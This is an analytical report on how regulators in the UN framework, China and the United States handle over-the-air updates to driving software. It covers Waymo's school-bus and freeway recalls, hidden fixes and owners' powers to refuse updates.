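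For the lane-change model, the relevant approvals concern steering (UN Regulation No. 79) and driver-control assistance (No. 171). If the car drove itself in its lane, No. 157 on automated lane keeping would apply too. These regulations govern driving behavior. An amendment to No. 157 limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle, according to *UN R157* (2025) in GlobalAutoRegs' online archive of UN vehicle rules. An update that let the car change lanes on other roads would affect its approval.

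The 40-meter gap is harder to classify. An engineer could argue that the old test results still cover the car because the new network would pass the same tests, and then almost no retrained network would need a regulator's attention. Another could reply that those tests measured a network the car no longer uses, which would mean that every retrained network needs a regulator's attention. R156 contains no numerical threshold that would settle the matter.

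If the company finds that the update does not affect the approval, it writes down its reasons and releases the update. It must keep a record of the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the company sought approval, and confirmation that the software passed its tests. An authority can ask for this record but does not receive it in advance.

If the company does find an effect, it notifies the authority that granted the approval. The authority may accept that the modified vehicle still complies, or it may require a new test report from a technical service, a testing body that works for approval authorities. The authority then confirms the approval, extends it to the modified vehicle or refuses the extension.

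The RX software identification number (RXSWIN) links a car's software to the car's approvals. The X stands for a regulation, so RX79SWIN identifies the steering software relevant to Regulation No. 79. The company keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, and an inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The number must change only when a software modification leads to an extension or a new approval. If the company decides that updating the lane-change model requires neither, an inspector will read the same number before and after the update. Someone would have to ask for the register to see the new version listed.

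RDW, the Dutch approval authority, describes a similar division of work for cybersecurity in *Software updates*. The manufacturer is responsible, and the authority checks that it takes that responsibility.

### The 2026 disputes

Type approval began as a check on new vehicles, while national registration law governs cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed updates to registered cars that affect type approval as an open problem, because national laws handled them differently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an action plan from November 2025 still included work on a numbering system for approvals extended by software updates.

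The first major revision of R156, the 01 series of amendments, addresses part of this problem by making RXSWINs mandatory. The original text had rules for vehicles that use an RXSWIN but did not require manufacturers to use one. Forty-two parties voted for the 01 series and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs. No country objected in the six months after the UN circulated the text, so the series became binding on June 4, 2026 on every country that applies R156, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). Countries and carmakers have spent 2026 arguing about what the new requirement means.

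They disagree about which approvals need a number. Under the interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a mid-2026 working paper, a company that updates registered cars must assign one to every approval it assesses for the update, except for a system it never plans to update. A separate proposal would write the numbers into 13 regulations, including those on steering, lane keeping and driver assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026). In February OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted that this would add much. It warned of a circular reference between R156 and the other regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In September OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA asked for a proposed duty to comply with the 01 series to be removed from the lane-keeping and driver-assistance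 regulations. The UN working party made no final decision that month and carried the proposal over to its next session.

The delay could hold back some updates. In September, Japan asked whether a company may carry out approval-relevant updates under a regulation that does not yet refer to the new provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. If the answer is no, a carmaker that concludes its lane-change model affects the approval could not send the model to existing cars until the amendments pass, while one that concludes the model does not affect it could send it at once.

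Japan also asked whether other countries' authorities may see a manufacturer's register, since the text appears to give access only to the authority that granted the approval. Countries that apply a UN regulation recognize each other's approvals, so a car approved in the Netherlands can be sold in Germany. If it crashed there, German officials might have to ask the Dutch authority which software versions correspond to the number.

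Another dispute concerns notice of new versions. When a car does not store its RXSWINs, the manufacturer has to declare the approval-relevant software versions to the authority and update the declaration with each new version. No other duty in R156 comes closer to requiring notice of every such change. Japan proposed in September to delete the duty. Its proposal of November 20 keeps the updated declarations and adds a link between each version and its RXSWIN, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For the lane-change model, an inspector would see from that link that a new version had an old number, and could reasonably ask the company why it saw no effect on the approval.

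Countries and carmakers also disagree about who should supervise the company. Germany reported a case in which one authority issued the SUMS certificate and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed in May that the same authority should do both. Carmakers replied that they deal with several authorities and would then need several approvals of one management system. A meeting on September 3 ended without consensus. Germany's concern is serious because R156 relies on the company's judgment, and an authority that has never examined how the company makes its judgments would struggle to question a particular one.

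### China's filings and permits

China's industry ministry (MIIT) and its market regulator (SAMR) issued a joint notice on February 25, 2025 that divides updates into four cases. The law firm CMS describes them in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*:

- If an update leaves a car's main technical parameters unchanged, the company files it with both agencies and may then release it.
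- If an update changes those parameters, the company needs a product change permit as well as the filing.
- If an update concerns automated driving functions, the company needs a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market.
- If an update removes a defect or carries out a recall, recall law applies, and the company must at once stop making and selling the defective cars.

The main technical parameters are entries in a table that a company submits when it applies to sell a model. The notice added entries on sensing and positioning, driver assistance, parking, the driver's interface, the operating system, emergency assistance and updates. The company must support entries on performance with test reports and sign a promise that all the entries match the actual product. Companies had until June 1, 2025 to submit the new entries for models already on sale. This paperwork may partly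 explain why driver-assistance updates nearly stalled that April.

The company would probably only have to file the 40-meter model for its driver-assisted car, because the car would still have the same lane-change function. If the update also let the car start lane changes by itself to follow a navigation route, the entry for that function would probably change, and the company would need a permit. The same network in a Chinese robotaxi would fall under the rule for automated driving. As under R156, the company makes the first judgment, but here it has to tell both agencies even about updates it considers minor, which the authority may never hear of under R156.

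The notice contains no penalties of its own. Under the general recall rules, a company that fails to file required information and then ignores a correction order faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is very little for a carmaker. A company that refuses to cooperate with a defect investigation can be fined up to a million yuan and, in severe cases, lose its license. CMS also found the practical arrangements unclear, including which online filing platform SAMR meant companies to use.

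A mandatory national standard on software updates has applied in China since January 2026. Another, GB 47955-2026, will set safety requirements for driver assistance from January 1, 2027. It covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted driving systems, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Assessors will use track tests, road trials and document reviews. Over 30% of new passenger cars in China already have navigation-assisted driving.

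The 2025 notice requires cars to meet technical standards after an update as well as before it. Once GB 47955 applies to a model, its maker will therefore have to be sure that a retrained lane-change network still meets the standard. This gives the agencies a firmer basis for checking an update than a parameter table, in which two networks with the same function look identical.

### The United States and California

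Because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, no federal agency approves an update before release. The carmaker could send the 40-meter network to its driver-assisted cars without telling the government. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. These cars would also fall outside California's rules for autonomous vehicles, which cover only systems that can drive without constant human monitoring.

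The company's San Francisco robotaxis need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, the largest revision since it first allowed driverless vehicles in 2018. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that need approval in advance:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the permitted one
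- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as fog or snow
- another make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

New software alone is not on the list. A company must tell the DMV within ten business days if its representative's telephone number changes, but Article 3.8 does not require the same for a new lane-change network. The company could therefore install the 40-meter model in its robotaxis without an application, as long as they kept to the same roads, hours and conditions. The safety case it gave the DMV with its original application could then describe a network that no longer runs on any of its cars.

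If the company's permit covered only city streets, it would need approval to open a freeway service with the new model. It would have to submit an updated safety case, pay $3,275 and complete 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. It has 30 business days to tell the company whether the application is complete and another 30 to send back corrections. For vehicles that need no driver, it must also wait 30 days after a public notice before approving the application.

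The 25,000-mile requirement is a weak test for rare faults. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would meet it in five days. By the formula for canary groups, 25,000 miles without an event shows with 95% confidence only that the event happens less than about once in 8,300 miles. A fault that occurred at the rate of Waymo's known school bus citations would have had a 2% chance of appearing in that distance.

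California has stronger powers after release. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It used these powers against two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It acted against Pony.ai after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, because a tiny rounding error had made a diagnostic check get the car's position wrong and switch off the driving system. It acted against Cruise in 2023, after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian and the company was accused of misrepresenting what had happened. The DMV can now also cut the size of a fleet, limit its area or hours, or require a person on board. It can demand the software version involved in an incident and suspend a permit at once if a company deploys autonomous functions that it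 did not disclose.

The rules also require a manufacturer to certify that it will issue updates when they are needed for safety and by the date any relevant change in traffic law takes effect. It must keep its maps current as well.

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would add a federal requirement for manufacturers to submit detailed safety cases, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The bill would also strengthen NHTSA's authority and override conflicting state bans. Representative Robert Latta introduced it on February 5, and a House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 on party lines. In May 2026 it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the firm expected changes before it could advance. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, puts more weight on operational limits.

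Greenberg Traurig's description of the House bill mentions no federal power to approve individual updates. If the bill required the company to revise and resubmit its safety case after retraining the lane-change model, NHTSA would have a description of the new network before any crash. Otherwise, the federal copy would go out of date like California's.

The table shows how different rules would treat three versions of the lane-change update. The columns for R156, China and US federal law concern the driver-assisted car.

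| Update | R156 | China | US federal law | California robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, same functions and roads | Company decides; if it finds no effect on the approval, it records this and releases | Filing with both agencies, then release | Nothing in advance | Nothing in advance |
| Lane changes on a new type of road | Extension of the approval, if the company finds that the update affects it | Change permit if the parameter table changes; otherwise filing | Nothing in advance | DMV approval |
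| Repair of a dangerous lane change | Same assessment as for any other update | Recall procedure | No approval; recall rules apply | No approval unless the repair involves a listed change |

### Whether prior approval delays safety fixes

The main objection to prior approval is that people remain exposed to a known fault while officials read the application. Waymo's school bus repair reached every car within 18 days of the decision. If California had required the repair to go through the procedure it now uses for a larger operating scope, the 30-day public notice alone would have delayed the first installation by a month, and two full review periods would have taken 12 weeks. At the rate of the known citations, a month's delay would have led to about 7 more citations, and 12 weeks to about 20. The true number of illegal passings would have been higher.

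Waymo could have reduced that harm by keeping its cars off the road during school hours or returning to the previous version. Restricting hours might have required an application, though. Most of California's list applies only when a company expands what its vehicles may do, but the entry on hours covers any modification, which, read literally, includes a reduction.

The objection is therefore strong for repairs, but it does not justify releasing the 40-meter model without review. That model repairs nothing, and during a six-week wait passengers would only spend a little more time in traffic. Carmakers often put repairs and new features in the same release, so delaying one delays both, but they can release them separately, which is easier when releases are small.

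Existing systems already let most repairs through quickly. Under R156, a company can release a security patch that does not change approved characteristics as soon as it has documented the patch. In China, defect repairs follow recall law, and if a repair changes the main parameters, the company needs a change permit before it resumes production. China's permits have not stopped updates in general. Releases nearly doubled in a year, although the earlier period included the April stall and was unusually low. The totals do not show whether any particular safety fix arrived late.

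Supporters of prior approval can reply that without it the vendor alone decides which changes are significant. The vendor has a reason to call few of them significant, because a significant change may wait weeks for an authority, while a minor one can be released the same day. The vendor's decision may get no outside review unless something goes wrong, and the authority that later examines the file will read the vendor's own account.

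A company can make a large change harder to catch by dividing it into small updates. It could reduce the gap its vehicles accept from 60 meters to 40 in ten updates of two meters, each of which would look trivial compared with the previous version. Comparing every version with the approved one would reveal the full change. California does this for speed by measuring the 15 mph allowance from the speed on the permit, so two increases of 10 mph together require approval. R156 also requires companies to look for functions that have changed since the original approval. But neither rule has a measure for a change in behavior that adds no function and breaks no limit.

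Prior approval would not have caught every fault, however. A safety case for Waymo's August release would have shown an official only the company's own test results, and the company had not suspected a problem with school buses. Reviewers could have found the fault only by running school bus scenarios themselves. The stronger reason for outside review is that the company, which gains from a quick answer, would no longer decide whether its own update is significant.

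A better rule would classify updates by their effect on other people. A change that only makes the machine more cautious could go out immediately, with notice to the regulator. A change that widens the operating scope, or reduces a safety margin by more than a set amount, would need approval first. For the lane-change model, the margin could be measured by how hard the car behind has to brake, and an increase of over 60% would surely exceed any sensible allowance. The regulator would have to choose the margins and test scenarios in advance, or the vendor would still be deciding which updates are significant.

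Even this rule would miss faults in behavior that nobody thought to measure. Regulators could also check a random sample of the updates that vendors had classed as minor, and rerun some of the tests. R156 already requires the necessary records, and China's filings would provide a list to sample from. Sampling one in fifty of China's 505 releases in the first half of 2026 would have meant about ten checks.

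## Recalls carried out by remote update

In the United States, a company does not need official approval before it updates a vehicle's driving software, but if the update repairs a safety defect, the company has to carry out a recall. A recall requires the company to report the defect to NHTSA, tell owners about it and repair it without charge. These duties are the same whether a mechanic replaces a part or the company updates the software remotely.

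### When a remote fix counts as a recall

A manufacturer's recall duties begin when it decides that its vehicles or equipment have a safety-related defect. Under federal law, a defect can be in how a vehicle performs as well as in its parts, and it is related to safety if it exposes the public to an unreasonable risk of accidents. Software that makes a car drive dangerously meets both definitions.

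The manufacturer then has five working days to file a report. For example, Waymo's Safety Board decided on Friday, April 24, 2026, to recall software that could let robotaxis drive into floodwater. Waymo reported the defect on Friday, May 1, the last permitted day, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Companies often call their recalls voluntary, which means only that NHTSA did not order them. A company that has found a safety defect must still file a recall. If it denies that a defect exists, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, and the company can challenge the order in court.

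In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. NHTSA was already investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, but Tesla did not file a recall notice. On October 12, the agency wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file one whenever a remote update reduces an unreasonable safety risk caused by a defect.

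Eleven days later, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta to owners who had joined a trial. Within a day, some of them reported false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer, which made the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Tesla withdrew the release within hours and sent out a corrected version on October 25. It then filed a recall for 11,704 cars, although the danger had already passed.

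It is harder to tell whether a change in driving behavior repairs a defect or merely improves the car. The hypothetical lane-change model that accepts a 40-meter gap is an example. If the carmaker went back to 60 meters because passengers found the shorter gap unpleasant, it could reasonably call the change an improvement. If a driver behind had crashed while braking for one of its cars, NHTSA would probably treat the same change, made with identical files, as the repair of a defect.

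Almost every update to driving software makes some dangerous situation less likely. If each one were a recall, NHTSA would receive a report from every robotaxi company every few weeks, and owners would stop reading the notices. The law therefore leaves room for judgment about which risks are unreasonable, and the manufacturer makes that judgment first.

### The Waymo school bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps a robotaxi from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, but left that feature unchanged. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another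 priority vehicle nearby. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

In Waymo's first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. On the same day in Atlanta, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, halted, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, near students getting off. It is unclear whether these were the same event, because Waymo did not name the city in its report and the two accounts differ slightly on how the car moved.

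In October Waymo's engineers studied why such events had become more common, found the interaction between the new predictions and the old feature, and wrote a fix. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on October 17. On October 30 Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. Waymo's chronology in the recall report NHTSA published lists no limit on service during those weeks and no return to the previous version.

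Austin's school district wrote to Waymo on November 20, asking it to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district had evidence that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including at least five times after Waymo said it had updated its cars. In one case, a Waymo car passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

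techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that the district told Reuters that Waymo had refused to pause and that another car had passed a bus on December 1 while children were boarding. Waymo instead met school officials, and the two sides began collecting data on school buses together (The Washington Times, 2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December.

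The district had the better case for a pause, which would have covered a few hours on school days and could have ended once the December tests showed that the fix worked. Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that its records showed cars proceeding cautiously when nobody was present, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. If the cars really were better, a pause would have moved some passengers into cars whose drivers pass buses more often. But Waymo published no rates for either its cars or human drivers, and the district had video of a child in the road.

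It is also unclear how many of the disputed passings involved repaired cars. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five November incidents after Waymo's update, while The Washington Times gave at least three after the installation period. Between November 5 and 17, some cars ran the new software and some ran the old. A passing on November 10 is therefore evidence about the fix only if it is known which version the car was running.

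On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asking whether it had stopped or would stop service at the times the district wanted, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for the fix. By then the fix had been in every car for a week. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, eight days after the email and 33 days after the committee approved the hotfix.

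Waymo might have reached the same decision without the email, since the committee had started to analyze the risk on October 30. The board's review included figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is a weak test of unreasonable risk because many people pass school buses illegally, so a company could leave a known fault in place as long as its cars behaved no worse than careless drivers.

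The 33-day gap also shows a weakness in the reporting rule. The five working days start when the company decides that a safety defect exists, so a company that makes the repair before deciding can keep it out of the public record for weeks. NHTSA can seek penalties from a manufacturer that should have recognized a defect sooner, but it would have to prove what the company knew and when.

Waymo's recall report, dated December 10, covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. The recalled product is the automated driving system, and the report gives its "production dates" as August 20 to November 5, 2025, which are the dates of two software releases. A car built in 2023 was therefore defective because of software it ran for about eleven weeks. Waymo sent no notices to owners because it owned every car.

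NHTSA had meanwhile sent Waymo twelve detailed requests in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for the exact software version on each car at the time of each incident, and for the number of times each car had ever encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA could use the second figure to calculate passings per encounter, a much better measure than citations per mile. It also asked for video of each event alongside a reconstruction of the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for others. Waymo had until January 20 to answer, and late or incomplete answers could bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

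NHTSA also asked for information beyond the incident, including every related design change since March 2020, with the versions before and after each, and any related change that Waymo might install within the next 120 days. The open investigation thus gave the agency advance notice of updates connected with school buses, which federal law does not otherwise provide.

### Passings after the fix

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the next lane on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo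 car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The driver behind it followed. NTSB investigators found that six vehicles had passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and that there was no crash.

This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The software stopped correctly and did not drive off to clear the way for the bus, but it then acted on a wrong answer from a person. The car would have passed the bus even if the hotfix had worked perfectly. Someone watching from the curb could not tell the two failures apart, and a district that counts passings has no reason to separate them. Waymo was responsible for both, since it designed the system in which one mistaken answer could send a waiting car past a bus.

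The five human drivers lend some support to Waymo's comparison with people. But observations from one morning on one street are not enough to tell how often either group passes buses, so they do not show that Waymo's cars do it less often.

Two days later another Waymo car passed a bus that served a special-needs route. By then the Austin district's count had reached 24, Ekbatani wrote. The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, according to Education Week (2026), which also reported nine passings in Atlanta since May 2025. The faulty release came three months after that, in August, so it cannot have caused any of the nine that happened before then.

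On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, the procedure it uses to check whether a recall has worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA stated that most of the incidents investigators had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. Investigators will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

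NHTSA did not publish the number of incidents, and its statement that most came after the fix is less damning because that period was much longer. If the incidents run from mid-September 2025 to early November 2026, about 9 school weeks fall before the remedy date and about 36 after it. If the weekly number of passings had stayed the same, 80% of them would fall in the later period. If only 51% did, the weekly number fell by about three quarters, and if 90% did, it more than doubled. NHTSA's statement is consistent with all three cases. The fleet also grew during the year, so the weekly number per car would have fallen somewhat more, or risen somewhat less, than these figures.

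Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both this and NHTSA's finding can be true, since the later incidents may fall mostly between November and March. The lack of citations is evidence of improvement, given that Waymo's cars drew 12 in seven weeks during the autumn of 2025. It is weaker evidence than a statement that no car had passed a bus, because the months since March include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on a camera or an officer and on someone's decision to issue it.

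The query may show that the hotfix corrected the interaction it targeted and that cars passed buses for other reasons. Waymo would then have completed the recall it described, but children in Austin would have faced the same danger as before. A remedy is easier to complete when the defect is described narrowly, so investigators need to examine the cars' behavior as well as the stated cause.

### Recalls that begin with a restriction

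In 2026 Waymo responded to other faults by limiting where and when its cars could drive, then repairing the software. The first case began on April 20, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy was a remote update that made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but did not change how they reacted to it.

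The freeway case took longer and went worse. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures. On May 18, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

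Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. Its Safety Board asked for more data on June 1 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the software remedy as still in development. Waymo began installing the new software on June 16. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo reported in the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it resumed freeway driving from June 25 and finished installing the update on June 29.

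The repair failed that autumn. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One day after three cars drove into an active construction zone, another used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, until officers blocked its way. California's DMV called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

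Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy yet except to keep its cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The other recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed.

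| Recall | Vehicles | Waymo's first step | Software fix at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Hotfix, with service continuing | In every car |
| Flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Weather and map limits on the day of the event | In development |
| Freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | No freeway driving | In development |
| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | No freeway driving | In development |
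| Traffic directed by hand (November 2026) | 4,488 | Software update | In every car |

The effect of a restriction is easier to predict than that of new software. A car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, but nobody could be as sure in June that software trained or tuned on the closures of April and May would recognize those set up in October. A canary group would not have helped much, because troublesome closures were too rare for a small group to meet many of them.

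Restrictions cost the vendor money every day they last, which gives it a reason both to finish the repair and to lift the restrictions early. Waymo lifted its freeway restrictions twice in 2026, and both times its cars drove into closed lanes again. Recall law did not require Waymo to prove to NHTSA that the repair worked before returning to the freeways. In California, the state regulator that issues Waymo's permit finally kept its cars off the freeways.

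By contrast, Waymo kept its fleet in full service through the seven weeks of school bus citations, even after October 30, when it knew the cause of the fault. It may have assessed the harm differently. It had recorded no collision with a child, and it wrote in the recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while a car passed a bus. But the law makes every driver wait because children run into the road from places where drivers cannot see them, and better sensors only partly remove that problem.

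### What a recall adds when the vendor owns every vehicle

Recalls were designed for companies that had sold their products and needed to find them again. Waymo does not have to locate owners or send them letters. It knows the software version on every car and can update them all within two weeks. A skeptic could fairly ask what purpose a recall serves once the repair is in place.

When the fix is a remote update, the main purpose left for a recall is to provide a public account. Before December 2025, outsiders had news footage and the school district's letters about Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. The recall report identified the software release that caused the passings, what had changed in it and which older feature was involved. It also gave the date Waymo noticed the problem and the number of citations it knew of. Parents, rival companies and injured people's lawyers can read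 the report for free. Waymo would have had little reason to publish these details on its own.

Waymo's three recall reports differ in how well they explain the fault. The school bus report explains the mechanism step by step. The flood report describes what the car did but not why it kept going. The freeway report gives two possible causes joined by "and/or". NHTSA's form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, and it is blank in all three reports. None of them explains why Waymo's tests had missed the fault, which would be the most useful thing for other vendors to know.

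The school bus defect began with one release and ended with another, so it was a regression. The flood and freeway reports both give production dates starting on March 17, 2022, about four years before the events, which implies that those weaknesses were long-standing. If so, comparing the newest release with the previous one would not have exposed them, and rolling back to an earlier release would not have fixed them.

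A recall also puts the remedy under review, although NHTSA does not approve it beforehand. The agency replied to the flood report on May 11 with a notice that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and had to file an amended report. It also reminded Waymo that every recall requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. For an ordinary carmaker, those reports show how many owners have brought in their cars. They show very little about a fleet the vendor has already fully updated, because they do not measure whether the cars now behave properly.

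The recall query fills part of that gap. Investigators need a recall's stated defect and remedy date before they can ask whether the remedy worked. NHTSA could separate the school bus incidents that happened before the repair from those that happened after it only because Waymo had formally recorded November 17 as the day the repair was complete. The agency also uses recall queries for cars that people own. In October 2026 it opened one into Ford's 2024 recall of Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze while the truck was in reverse. Dealers had installed new software as the remedy, but five owners complained of frozen images afterwards.

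This review is less useful because it covers only repairs that the vendor has declared to be recalls and because it came almost a year after the school bus fix. For most of that year, Waymo's cars kept driving past schools with a repair that the agency now doubts.

### Hidden fixes

A hidden fix is a repair of a safety defect that the manufacturer sends out as an ordinary update, without a recall. Manufacturers may be tempted to do this because a recall brings headlines, questions from investigators and material for lawsuits, and companies that file promptly can look more dangerous than companies that file nothing. Waymo's five recalls in twelve months may reflect worse software than its competitors have, more miles driven, or a greater readiness to report, and the number of recalls alone isn't enough to tell which.

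In June 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, to investigate the 7.3-liter gasoline engine in some Ford vans and trucks from 2021 and 2022. The petitioner alleges that the engine gets too little oil at low idle, which wears out parts until the vehicle loses power at highway speed. The petitioner also alleges that Ford knew the cause and released a software patch that raised the idle speed to about 1,000 revolutions per minute, without a recall or a notice to owners. NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. The allegations are unproven, and an automaker may have other reasons to change an idle speed.

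An attentive owner might notice a faster idle, but outsiders can detect a change in how a robotaxi predicts the movements of buses only through its results. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras that the school district had fitted to its buses to catch human drivers. Many faults in driving software are not recorded by anyone outside the company. If a vendor finds one in its own logs, repairs it overnight and decides that the risk was never unreasonable, NHTSA may have no way to learn of that decision and question it.

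China has tried to close this gap by requiring notice of updates in general. In November 2020 its market regulator told carmakers to file remote updates with it. A carmaker that uses an update to remove a defect must submit a recall plan, and if the update fails to remove the defect or creates a new one, the company must recall the cars again. In June 2021 Tesla recalled more than 285,000 cars in China under this procedure because drivers could switch on cruise control by accident, and it repaired most of them remotely. In 2025 China's industry ministry tightened its permits for driving updates and said one aim was to stop companies from using updates to conceal defects.

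Under the Chinese rule, a company can still describe a repair as an improvement, but it must file that description with the authority that handles recalls. Officials there can compare it with complaints and crash reports about the same model, and a filing soon after a cluster of similar complaints would look suspicious. In the United States, a company can hide a repair by saying nothing about it, and the agency has no list of updates to check against its complaints.

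China's fines for failing to file are small, so a lot depends on whether officials make the comparison. With 505 releases in half a year, containing thousands of feature changes, they would need to choose which to check. The most promising would be updates to steering, braking or driving software on models that have recently drawn complaints about the same function. NHTSA could do something similar without a change in its recall duties by asking robotaxi companies for their release histories whenever it opens an investigation, as it did with Waymo in December 2025.

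## Who can refuse or postpone an update

Waymo could install its school bus repair in every car because it owned the whole fleet. Most cars and many robots belong to someone other than the vendor, and the owner may have some say over the vendor's software. What people often call the owner's consent involves five separate powers.

Suppose the carmaker offers its lane-change model, which accepts a 40-meter gap instead of 60, to the owner of a driver-assisted car. The owner may be able to do some of the following:

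1. Be told: learn before installation what will change.
2. Be asked: keep the update out until she agrees to it.
3. Postpone: install it next week or next month.
4. Decline for good: keep the 60-meter model for as long as she has the car.
5. Go back: return to the 60-meter model after trying the new one.

An owner can have some of these powers without the others. A car that shows an "install" button with no description requests the owner's consent without explaining the update. If the request returns every evening until she accepts, she can postpone the update but not decline it.

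### What the law gives car owners

R156, the UN regulation on vehicle updates, covers the first power and part of the last. According to Zastrow, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user, before a remote update, its purpose, the changes to the car's functions, how long it will take, and which functions will not work in the meantime. A carmaker could put "improved lane changes" on the screen, leave out the 40 meters, and install the model overnight without asking the user, because R156 does not require it to ask.

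R156 also requires a car to be able to restore the previous software version or enter a safe state if an update fails. This protects an owner whose installation is interrupted. If the new version installs correctly but the car then drives worse, the update has not failed in this sense, and R156 gives the owner no right to the previous version.

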